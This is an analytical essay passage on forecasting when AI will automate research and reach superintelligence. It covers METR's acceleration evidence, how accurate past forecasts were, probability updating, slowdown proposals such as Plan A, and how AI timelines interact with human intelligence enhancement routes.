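This changes Cotra's calculation a good deal. If algorithms normally provide two thirds of progress, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Under Greenblatt's exponents, that takes 5.3 times the labour if the supply of chips for experiments is fixed, but only 2.5 times if the supply grows in proportion to labour. The lower figure is much easier to reconcile with OpenAI's survey and METR's pilot.

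However, Tadepalli infers the extra chips from what a sensible company would do, and has no data showing that Anthropic added them. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, explains that Tadepalli also assumes every extra chip costs the same. If chips get more expensive as a company uses more of them, the company will add fewer, and AI deserves more of the credit. The cost of an extra chip would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling of chips to bring AI's share of the credit back to 80%. One Anthropic employee did tell METR that only ideas and computing power now limited the work.

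Anthropic could answer the question by publishing one graph of the computing power it has used for experiments since 2024, but it has kept such details private. METR says much of the evidence it saw but could not publish was open to several interpretations.

For a forecast, the cause of last year's acceleration matters less than whether it can continue. Companies may have diverted some of the extra chips from training or serving customers, which they can't keep doing for long. New chip factories take years to build, even though AI can improve an algorithm in an afternoon. If the acceleration requires ever more chips, it will eventually slow to the pace at which companies can buy them.

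### Google DeepMind's recovery

Tadepalli argues that if a company's own AI now largely determined how fast it progressed, a company that started with weaker AI should have fallen further behind. The best available comparison is Google DeepMind, whose public models looked much weaker than those of Anthropic and OpenAI in May. By late November, two of its newer ones, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon, were doing extremely well on benchmarks.

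DeepMind has also published results on how far AI automates the company's research. Tadepalli thinks the results look closer to OpenAI's than to what METR found at Anthropic, so DeepMind seems to have caught up without a speed-up like Anthropic's. The comparison is rough because DeepMind was reporting on itself, while METR is an outside team that could examine Anthropic's data.

Tadepalli accepts that DeepMind's unreleased models may still be well behind those of its rivals. Catching up may also be easier than leading, because a follower can see which approaches have worked. An investigation at DeepMind like METR's at Anthropic, using the same index and starting date, would show whether the two companies had reached a similar level with very different amounts of help from AI.

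### Erdil's later date

Patel (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at DeepMind, together in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil expects the feedback loop to be weaker than Kokotajlo does. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040.

Most of their disagreement is about a "software-only singularity", in which the stock of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed while AIs keep finding more efficient ways to use them. AI would eventually improve by many orders of magnitude, with something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is thin and gives it a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years. In Patel's summary, Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

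Ten years of progress in six months is an average of 20 times the normal pace. In the simplified calculation above, progress would reach that pace around September 2027 if each doubling took the same amount of progress as the one before, in early 2030 if it took twice as much, and in the mid-2030s if it took three times as much. Erdil and Kokotajlo can therefore reasonably draw very different forecasts from the same year of acceleration, because a single doubling doesn't show how much harder the next one will be.

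A company whose chip supply stayed flat for a year would provide a good test. If its algorithms kept improving faster and faster, Erdil would have good reason to forecast an earlier date. If they improved for a few months and then slowed, the limited chip supply would be the most likely explanation. Leading companies are unlikely to try this voluntarily, but a chip shortage could force one to.

Even Erdil sees a one-in-five chance of such an upheaval within about two years, which is high. The two men agreed that society needs a plan in either case.

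### From AI research to everything else

Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to take over AI research in 2027. Tadepalli's most important objection is that, even if that happens, METR's report is no evidence that AI would soon match top experts at virtually everything. METR studied how AI speeds up AI research, while people who expect a long wait mostly argue that a lack of data will hold up progress elsewhere.

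AI research can produce its own data, since a researcher can test a training method by running it and looking at the score. A surgeon or a diplomat learns from far fewer cases, and it may take years to see whether a decision was right. Tadepalli finds it plausible that scarce data and slow feedback will hold AI back in such fields, but has not studied the question closely.

Kokotajlo replies that inefficient learning from data is itself a research problem. Once AI has fully automated AI research and progress has sped up dramatically, he expects such weaknesses to "melt away relatively quickly". People learn most jobs from much less data than language models need, so better learning methods must be possible, but that doesn't show that automated researchers would find them within months. Even an AI that learned as efficiently as a surgeon would need some surgical experience, though many copies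 could share what each learned.

This disagreement can be tested before research is fully automated. The objection about data would be much weaker if AI could learn an unfamiliar job in a few weeks from the instructions and practice that a new employee gets, and stronger if AI improved rapidly at programming and mathematics but remained mediocre at such jobs. Erdil has made two related predictions for 2027: AI will be able to beat any video game on the online shop Steam, and it will control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Success at both would not show that AI can learn jobs where feedback is slow.

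### Whether there is a single event to date

Part of the dispute comes from people predicting the dates of different events. Mowshowitz writes that "timelines" can refer to an AI with particular abilities, its effects on the physical world, the moment when people can no longer change the outcome, AI running AI research without people, an open takeover by AI, or human extinction. He adds that self-improvement doesn't begin at one fixed moment, but still finds it useful to speak of a point at which it has clearly started.

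Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that are often made together: that AI will soon automate most AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Each claim is about the direction of change as well as its speed and scale. A person can agree that AI is heading towards automated research and still doubt that the rest will follow within months.

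There is also doubt about the concept of superintelligence. Davidmanheim (2025), in *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, asks whether it has limits or can rise to levels that people could never understand. Chess programs play far better than anyone, but people can still follow their games. If many fields are like chess, the best possible performance may not be very far above the best human performance. Even a perfect machine might then be unable to meet the AI Futures Project's definition in some professions, because the definition requires a lead over the median professional twice as large as the best human's.

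Observers can record when AI overtakes top experts in each of a few dozen professions, although no experiment can settle how "superintelligence" should be defined. Treating superintelligence as one event will have been a harmless simplification if most of those dates fall within a year or so. If they are spread over decades, a forecast with a single date will have been of little use for predicting when AI would overtake experts in any particular field.

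### Slowing down on purpose

AI companies could also decide to slow down. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. On 30 November he revealed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January.

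Lifland estimates that a six-week delay to a product postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This is mainly because researchers keep using existing models to improve their methods, so the later training run should produce a better model than the earlier one would have. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones has a larger effect, because it applies to every such model. Lifland estimates that if the company keeps to this throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

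In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds this absurdly little. He compares Anthropic to a driver who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. His example has six more generations of models before AI reaches the dangerous level, so the waits would total 84 days. The modelled delays are shorter because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse.

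Amodei had hoped to gain a year or two. On Gould and Bostock's estimate for a 60-day wait, each day of waiting delays superintelligence by about two days. If that ratio held for longer waits, a one-year delay would require every leading company to wait nearly six months after every new model. The AI Futures Project would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

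Anthropic's experiment could also help with the dispute about uplift. For two weeks after each new model, the company's researchers will have to keep using the previous one. If their output jumps when they switch, the new model is making a large difference to research. If the company's records barely show a change, people have probably overestimated how much each generation of AI speeds up the next.

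## How accurate past forecasts were and how a forecast should change

Nobody can yet check a forecast of superintelligence for 2027 or 2040, but the dates of many older and shorter-term forecasts have passed. Kandel's date for memory drugs passed in 2012 without a drug. Several groups have scored forecasts about AI, and most of the recent results show that AI improved faster than people expected.

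### Always twenty years away

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), the best-known study of old AI predictions, found little sign of skill. It used a database of 257 predictions going back to 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. Experts' dates were often fifty years apart. About a third of the experts (21 of 62) expected human-level AI 16 to 25 years after they made their prediction, as did 13 of the 33 non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

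Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. The theory fit the data poorly, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

They blame the poor results partly on a lack of feedback. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, while someone who predicts human-level AI may wait a whole career to find out if they were right. It is also harder to predict when a new idea will arrive than when steady work will be finished. They give the example of the Riemann hypothesis, which has gone unproven for so long that they think a proof is probably not close.

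The study could measure disagreement but not accuracy, because nobody knew the right date. Experts and amateurs who gave the same date could both have been right. Fifteen failed predictions is also a very small sample, and only fairly short-range predictions could have failed by 2012. MIRI later pointed out that the predictions were probably also biased because people who thought AI was close were more likely to publish one.

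### Superforecasters and experts

Shorter-term forecasts can be compared with what happened. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 questions that had come due. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what AI achieved.

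| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts did better. The same rapid improvement in language models drove all four results, so they are far from independent. It is more accurate to treat them as one surprise, which the experts thought two to four times as likely as the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, that ratio would be about 65.

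Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Some of the experts' success on AI may therefore come from a general optimism about technology that turned out to be wrong for hydrogen.

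Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple program that extrapolated existing trends. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but even the median did not clearly beat the program.

Other reviews of forecasts from this period mostly found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023. Machine-learning researchers improved in the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. Open Philanthropy published an analysis that found Metaculus users underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated other measures, such as growth in computing power. The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 did better. After the release of ChatGPT, Asterisk's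 *Through a Glass Darkly* checked their answers on 32 milestones and judged them "just right" overall.

### Good on benchmarks, poor on revenue

By 2025 some forecasters had become good at predicting benchmarks a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores 421 people, most of them recruited through the newsletter and X posts of AI Digest, which published the survey. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. Their median forecasts were slightly too high for a programming benchmark (88% against an actual 81%) and much too low for a cybersecurity one (62% against 82%).

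The survey's forecasters did worst on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the true figure was about $30 billion. Cotra, who came third in the survey, reports on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she expected only $17 billion and was too optimistic on nearly every benchmark.

This result is surprising because most people expect AI to do better on tests than in the market. Epoch AI thinks the survey's outdated starting figure for revenue explains part of the error, but tripling the correct figure would have given about $19 billion, which is still far too low.

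### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because it makes many numerical predictions with dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that real events had moved at 65% of the story's pace overall, so something that takes ten months in the story takes about fifteen in reality. At that pace, the story's year of rapid progress would begin in late 2027. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved the start to mid-2028 and superintelligence to mid-2030.

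The predictions behind the average varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, ahead of the $18 billion the story predicted. The story also predicted that the best score on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule, so counting all 15 equally gives a higher grade than grouping them by type.

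The grade for time horizons depends on which of the group's predictions is used. Progress was 104% as fast as in a typical run of its model, but 66% as fast as in the mistaken graph it had shared. The grade for how much AI speeds up research is also doubtful. After publication, a METR study led the forecasters to lower their estimate for early 2025. The AI Futures Project told a reader that, as a result, its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. The comparison with the story therefore shows hardly any progress, even though AI's contribution may have grown during the year.

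Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, but they published every prediction and result so that others could check. They also acknowledged errors. They had predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead, for example, and later judged its real lead to be two months at most. But the predictions for 2025 concern the period before the intelligence explosion, so even a perfect grade would be little evidence about whether AI can go from automating coding to superintelligence in a single year.

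### Who was closest by late 2026

Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the widest comparison so far, and found that AI company leaders were more accurate than most other forecasters. Superforecasters and the public greatly underestimated the pace of progress, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd calculates that someone would have done well by expecting what the leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months.

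| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
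| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem (AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 (the Navier–Stokes problem, about the flow of fluids) |

The last forecast is the median from AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, which over a thousand researchers answered. It was wrong by about 28 years. Todd had expected more of AI than most people, but gave only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

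Company leaders do much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which counts only one of five settled forecasts as correct. The failures include Elon Musk's forecast of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Amodei's and Altman's forecasts for AI coders and agents. The two assessments differ partly because they score missed deadlines differently. If a leader predicts something in six months and it takes 15, the Ledger counts the forecast as wrong, while Todd counts it as roughly right. The Ledger also looks for the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are more likely to be extreme.

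Forecasters underestimated AI's test scores and sales, but most were right about its effect on the economy. Todd notes that they expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now, and there have been none.

### From next year's benchmark to superintelligence

Accuracy on short-range questions is weak evidence of accuracy on long-range ones. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on the risks of the coming century. In the survey for 2025, people who expected machines to do every task by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected a longer wait. Epoch AI points out that forecasters can agree on next year's scores and still disagree by decades about what those scores mean, as Lifland and Erdil do.

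Some judgments of long-range forecasts also assume an outcome that is not yet known. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* praises the premises of Cotra's 2020 model but judges its conclusion twenty years too late. That may prove right, but transformative AI has not arrived, so the judgment rests on comparing Cotra's date of about 2050 with newer forecasts.

Some forecasts will soon be tested more directly. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance that Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" would come true by its early 2027 deadline at around 6%. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), experts gave a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave 1%. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the superforecasters did not think advanced AI was more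 likely than not to arrive before 2060.

### How a probability should change

Forecasters should not expect their next revision to move their estimate up or down on average. Suppose one gives a 40% chance that AI will take over AI research by the end of 2028, and a study of the latest progress is due next month. They see a 30% chance that the study will find a clear acceleration, which would raise their estimate to 75%. Otherwise they would lower it to 25%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is 0.3 × 75% + 0.7 × 25%, or 40%, which is their current estimate.

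In this example the estimate will probably fall, but the less likely rise would be larger, so the expected change is zero. If the expected estimate after the study were 50%, the forecaster should say 50% now instead of waiting for the study.

This rule applies to probabilities but not to median dates. Suppose AI has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after n years is 0.9^n, which falls to one half after 6.6 years. Until AI arrives, the median date therefore stays 6.6 years away.

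| Start of year, if AI has not arrived | Median date | Chance by the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | July 2032 | 65% |
| 2027 | July 2033 | 61% |
| 2030 | July 2036 | 47% |
| 2035 | July 2041 | 10% |

The median moves a year later each year that AI doesn't arrive, even though the forecaster has made no mistake and learned nothing new about the technology. The figures in the last column still follow the rule. The figure at the start of 2026 is 65%, with a 10% chance that AI arrives during the year, which would raise it to 100%, and a 90% chance that AI doesn't, which would lower it to 61%. The average of these two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is still 65%.

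Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters tend to predict human-level AI in about twenty years, but this is not proof of bad reasoning. If the chance of it arriving is a constant 3.4% per year, the median arrival date is always twenty years away. On that assumption, the chance of getting from 1950 to 2012 without human-level AI was about 12%, which is unlikely but not absurd.

A long wait should still lead a forecaster to lower the estimated yearly chance of AGI. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains a model by Davidson in which each year is another attempt at AGI with a fixed but unknown chance of success. The estimate of that chance falls after each failure. In a simple version that starts at 10%, the estimate is 1/(10 + n) after n years without AGI. The median wait is nine years at the start and 19 years after a decade without AGI, so the median date moves two years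 later for every year that passes without it.

Forecasts based on a trend should slip much less. The invented forecast near the beginning had a median at the end of 2033 and gave AI a 3% chance of arriving in 2027. If 2027 passes without it, the median moves about four months later, assuming a 5% chance for 2034. Bad news, such as the failed trials of memory drugs, can justify a much larger change than the passing of time alone.

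### The revisions of 2025 and 2026

In the year to January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved about three and a half years later, from 2027 to December 2030. If the chance of AGI arriving were the same every year, a year passing without it would account for one year of that shift. The rest had to come from evidence or from finding mistakes, and most of it came from correcting the model. Forecasters who find a bug in their model should change the forecast immediately. If they only suspect bugs but have an idea which way these push the result, they should allow for them in advance, as Lifland did in April 2025 when he gave later dates than his own models produced.

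In 2026 the forecasts moved earlier, although the passing of time alone would have pushed the medians later. The AI Futures Project subtitled its April update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", which is a fair answer to anyone who took the delays of 2025 to mean that the dates would keep moving later. But Kokotajlo's published dates had moved later four times in a row and then earlier three times in a row. If both directions were equally likely each time, seven moves would change direction at most once about 11% of the time.

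This is weak evidence that he was taking in new information too gradually. Uneventful months make later dates more likely, and his statements did not all refer to the same milestone.

Reacting too strongly is also a mistake. Claude Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written in the spring of 2026, Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance and an unusually large training run. He argued that one model should hardly change the estimated trend, and he named results to watch, including whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend.

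Suppose a forecaster had put the chance of a lasting acceleration at 20%, and thought a model this strong was three times as likely if the acceleration was real. Seeing the model should move the odds from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 43%. A second equally strong surprise would raise the probability to 69%, and a third to 87%. Anthropic's later models fit a faster trend, so Todd's caution made his forecast less accurate. His caution was still reasonable in the spring, although "hardly change" was too strong if he gave the surprise anything like this weight.

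The jump in November was larger because the evidence was more surprising. The AI Futures Model had assigned a very low probability to the acceleration that METR's report implied. When a model does that badly, a forecaster should trust it somewhat less as well as change its inputs, and the group did both.

### Do forecasters follow one another?

The leading forecasters moved their dates later together in 2025 and earlier together in 2026. This doesn't necessarily mean they copied each other, because they were all reading the same METR results, and people who reason separately from the same news often move in the same direction. Even Kokotajlo and Lifland, who also shared a model, had medians for AGI that were four years apart in January 2026.

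The 2022 tournament is evidence that forecasters don't simply copy one another. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists and superforecasters argued for four months, with rewards for sharing their best arguments, and neither side changed the other's views much. But the two groups had different habits of thought, and colleagues who trust one another may well be easier to persuade.

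Agreement among forecasters is weaker evidence when they rely on the same data, even if they don't copy each other. If ten forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, their average is about as reliable as the average of two independent forecasters. Most of the forecasts that moved in November 2026 relied on METR's study of one company, so a dozen people reaching similar dates should add little confidence.

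Forecasters could show how much they influence one another by writing down each new date before seeing anyone else's. The RAND experts of 1964 gave their first answers before seeing a summary of the group's answers, so comparing the rounds gives at least a rough measure of how much the group influenced them.

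## How the AI dates and the enhancement dates affect each other

The earlier example, in which the first people produced by repeated embryo selection turn 25 in 2075, assumes that biologists will keep working at roughly today's pace for half a century. Anyone who expects AI to match top experts at virtually everything by 2030 can't consistently assume that. Most forecasts of superintelligence, in turn, assume that the people building AI will be no more able than they are now, which is safe if the forecast date is 2028 but doubtful if it is 2060.

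### A calendar from 2027

If work on each route begins in January 2027 and gets no special help from AI, a doctor could prescribe an existing drug within weeks, but a trial large enough to measure a small effect in healthy adults might last until 2029. Developers usually need 10 to 15 years to take a new drug from first research to approval.

The main obstacle for an implant is the number of connections. Neuralink planned 3,000 channels for 2026, and TsviBT guesses that a major gain would need over a million, which is about two and a half tenfold increases. If each tenfold increase takes three to five years and trials take another five, the implant would arrive between 2040 and 2045. GESDA forecasts enhancement around 2050.

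Parents who start IVF in early 2027 could have a child in early 2028, and that child would turn 25 in 2053. The table shows how long adults could benefit from each route before superintelligence arrived, if the route worked.

| Route | First adults benefit | Superintelligence in 2028 | In 2040 | In 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing drug | 2027 | 1 year | 13 years | 33 years |
| New drug | 2037 to 2042 | None | 0 to 3 years | 18 to 23 years |
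| Enhancing implant | 2040 to 2050 | None | None | 10 to 20 years |
| Embryo selected once | 2053 | None | None | 7 years |
| Repeated embryo selection | 2075 | None | None | None |

If superintelligence arrives in 2028, only existing drugs can have an effect before then, and their effects are small. If it arrives in 2040, a new drug might only just have reached the market. If it arrives in 2060, drugs and implants will have had decades to spread among adults, and the oldest people born from selected embryos will have worked for seven years with an advantage of a few IQ points. The larger gains from repeated selection would still come too late, because even if the first such child were born in 2035, that child would only turn 25 in 2060.

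TsviBT, who favours the genetic route, accepts much of this. *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* concedes that genetic methods are "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years. But TsviBT doubts that methods for adults would be much faster. An experiment on an adult brain might take a year to produce one result, and researchers can't test on animals instead because nobody has a good measure of animal intelligence that carries over to humans.

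A researcher who writes as kman, a prominent supporter of editing adults' brains, has become less hopeful too. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's latest scenario, kman calls an earlier essay on the subject "very overly optimistic" and says the method needs big breakthroughs in editing and delivery. kman still thinks it is worth pursuing, and is starting an organisation to map out possible methods for adults.

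### The late tail

The usefulness of a slow route to enhancement depends more on the chance that superintelligence arrives very late than on a forecaster's median date for it. If superintelligence has a 5% chance of arriving each year from 2027, there is a 26% chance that it won't have arrived by the start of 2053. With a 10% chance each year, that falls to 6%.

TsviBT uses the same yearly chances to estimate the value of speeding up enhancement. Suppose enhanced people would end the danger from AI in 50 years, and extra funding shortens that to 40. The benefit is the chance that AI would have arrived in the ten years between, which is about 5 percentage points at the lower yearly chance (0.95^40 − 0.95^50) and 1 point at the higher one.

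These figures are upper limits because they apply only if AI arriving first would be fatal and enhanced people would certainly prevent this. If enhanced people had a one-in-five chance of succeeding, the benefit would be 1 point or 0.2 points. Even 0.2 points would matter if human extinction were at stake, but other ways of spending the money might achieve more.

The assumption of a constant yearly chance also fits some forecasters' estimates better than others'. In August 2026, Lifland gave a 10% chance that even the Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070, while Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after April 2030. By Kokotajlo's numbers, a child selected today is very unlikely to grow up before superintelligence arrives unless somebody slows AI development.

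TsviBT thinks such confidence in early dates is unjustified, because today's AIs get most of their abilities by copying what people have already worked out. That argument has become harder to defend since researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, as there was no human proof to copy.

### How much AI could shorten the wait

In the best-known forecast of faster biology, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicts that AI able to do nearly everything biologists do, including directing experiments, would achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from major discoveries made about once a year, often new ways to measure or alter living things.

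The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests to him that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Many of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so a large number of AIs could work on them at once.

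Amodei expects the same acceleration in neuroscience and expects it to greatly expand people's cognitive abilities, though he thinks copying a brain into a computer would probably take longer than ten years. He also doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into one year, because experiments take time and researchers have to repeat them.

His argument about clinical trials is the hardest part of his forecast to apply to enhancement. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks a very effective drug could take about a year from start to finish.

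A vaccine is a poor comparison for a drug that helps healthy people learn. Trials can show within months whether a vaccine prevents infection, but a gain in learning might take a year of study to appear, and harm to a healthy brain might take longer. Regulators also had a pandemic to stop. AI can, however, shorten drug discovery, which comes before trials. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* reports that Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, said AI was cutting discovery from years to months.

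The next table uses invented but plausible figures. It assumes that AI makes research ten times as fast and cuts a drug's trials and approval from seven years to two. It also assumes that an implant's trials fall only from five years to three, because patients still need surgery and time to learn to use the device. The figures for repeated selection include the ten years doctors spend observing the first children from laboratory-made eggs.

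| Route | Usual time | Time with AI's help | Longest remaining step |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 12 years | 2.5 years | Trials and approval |
| Enhancing implant | 15 years | 4 years | Surgery and trials |
| Embryo selected once | 26 years | 26 years | Growing up |
| Repeated embryo selection | 48 years | 36 years | Growing up |

On these figures, AI makes drug development almost five times as fast but shortens repeated selection by only a quarter. Skipping the ten years of observation would shorten selection by almost as much again, but the risk to the children would be hard to justify.

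This help begins only when AI can do expert biology. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence follows that stage within months, too soon even for the drug. So faster AI progress could bring enhancement forward while making it less likely to come before superintelligence. If superintelligence arrived in 2028, it might well develop a better drug than people could have developed by 2040, but anyone who took it would be enhanced too late to help decide how to build the superintelligence.

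### The proposal to wait until 2040

A deliberate pause could lengthen the gap between expert-level AI and superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes how the United States and China might delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. This scenario, which the group calls Plan A, is a recommendation rather than a forecast. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that it was still good to recommend the right course even to people who would probably not listen.

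Under the plan, each country inspects the other's data centres, and AI companies publish their research. AI keeps improving until it matches top human experts in the mid-2030s, then stops there while people and AIs work out how to make superintelligence safe. The group gives something like this a 5% to 20% chance, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who interviewed Kokotajlo.

Here is what the delay would mean for each route:

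- *Existing drugs.* Researchers would have time to run the large trials in healthy adults that nobody has paid for.
- *New drugs.* With the help of expert-level AI, a project begun in 2035 could finish in mid-2037. This route gains the most, because without the delay a project begun in 2027 would miss superintelligence in 2030 by at least seven years.
- *Implants.* A project begun in 2035 could finish in 2039, leaving a year to spare and no room for a failed trial.
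- *Embryos.* A child selected in 2027 would be 12 in 2040.

The genetic route therefore needs a much longer delay. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, explains why the group does not plan for one. Treaties between rivals tend to collapse, and each country might hide about 1.5% of its chips. A secret project using those chips would need somewhat more than a decade to reach a dangerous level. The plan would allow the pause to continue past 2040 if safety research took longer than expected.

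The scenario also outlines an alternative called Plan S, an almost complete halt to AI research with no end date. If the halt began in 2030 and lasted 25 years, the child selected in 2027 would work for two years before it ended. It would have to last 45 years for people produced by repeated selection to reach adulthood before it ended, because AI would not be available to speed up the biology. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review of the scenario, expresses doubt that governments could slow AI research even tenfold without intrusive surveillance.

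The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved earlier since July, which makes Plan A more difficult. In the July interview, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, and the group now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Alexander says the technology for checking what data centres are doing would take one or two years to prepare. Governments would have to start almost immediately to have it in time.

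### Whether abler people would make AI safer

A reader asked why Plan S did not include human enhancement. One of the scenario's authors replied that enhancement seemed less important than many people thought, and that the subject would provoke hostility. The author also thought that raising the whole population's intelligence by 3 standard deviations would take at least 40 years or so, because most parents would wait for the first enhanced children to grow up before using the technology. The reader answered that the purpose of the extra time was enhancement.

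Supporters think the world needs more capable people to solve alignment, which means building an AI that reliably pursues the goals people intend it to have. *HIA and X-risk part 1*, also by TsviBT (HIA is human intelligence amplification), argues that alignment is short of good ideas rather than money. People may also have only one chance to get alignment right, so they can't rely on trial and error. Yudkowsky likewise hopes that a pause would give much more intelligent people time to solve it.

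TsviBT adds a version of Bostrom's "reversal test", arguing that making people less intelligent would not lower the danger from AI, and that today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one, so making people more intelligent would probably help. The first premise is doubtful, because a less intelligent humanity might be worse at making AI safe but might also take centuries longer to build AI.

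TsviBT gives the opposing case in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. Smarter people would speed up whatever work depends most on difficult ideas. This includes alignment, but also the search for new kinds of AI, which regulators would struggle to detect because researchers can do it on ordinary computers. Passing laws depends more on persuasion and politicians' time, so enhancement would help regulators less. AI companies might also hurry to finish before enhanced children grew up and stopped them.

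The scenario's author makes a similar objection, pointing out that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI are already highly intelligent. The reader who raised the question replied that most enhanced people would probably want to stop a race. Neither has direct evidence, because nobody knows what careers such people would choose.

The effect of enhancement on AI risk depends on whether it helps safety research more than it helps AI research. Suppose that superintelligence is 20 years away and a solution to alignment is 30. If enhanced people made both kinds of work 1.5 times as fast, superintelligence would arrive in about 13 years and the solution in 20. Superintelligence would still come first, and the world would face the danger sooner. If they made safety research twice as fast and AI research 1.2 times as fast, the solution would come first, after 15 years instead of nearly 17 for superintelligence.

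TsviBT replies that if society steers its most able people into dangerous work, that is itself a hard problem that more intelligence might help solve. Perhaps so, but governments and donors could also change what able people are paid to work on, which could take effect within a year or two.
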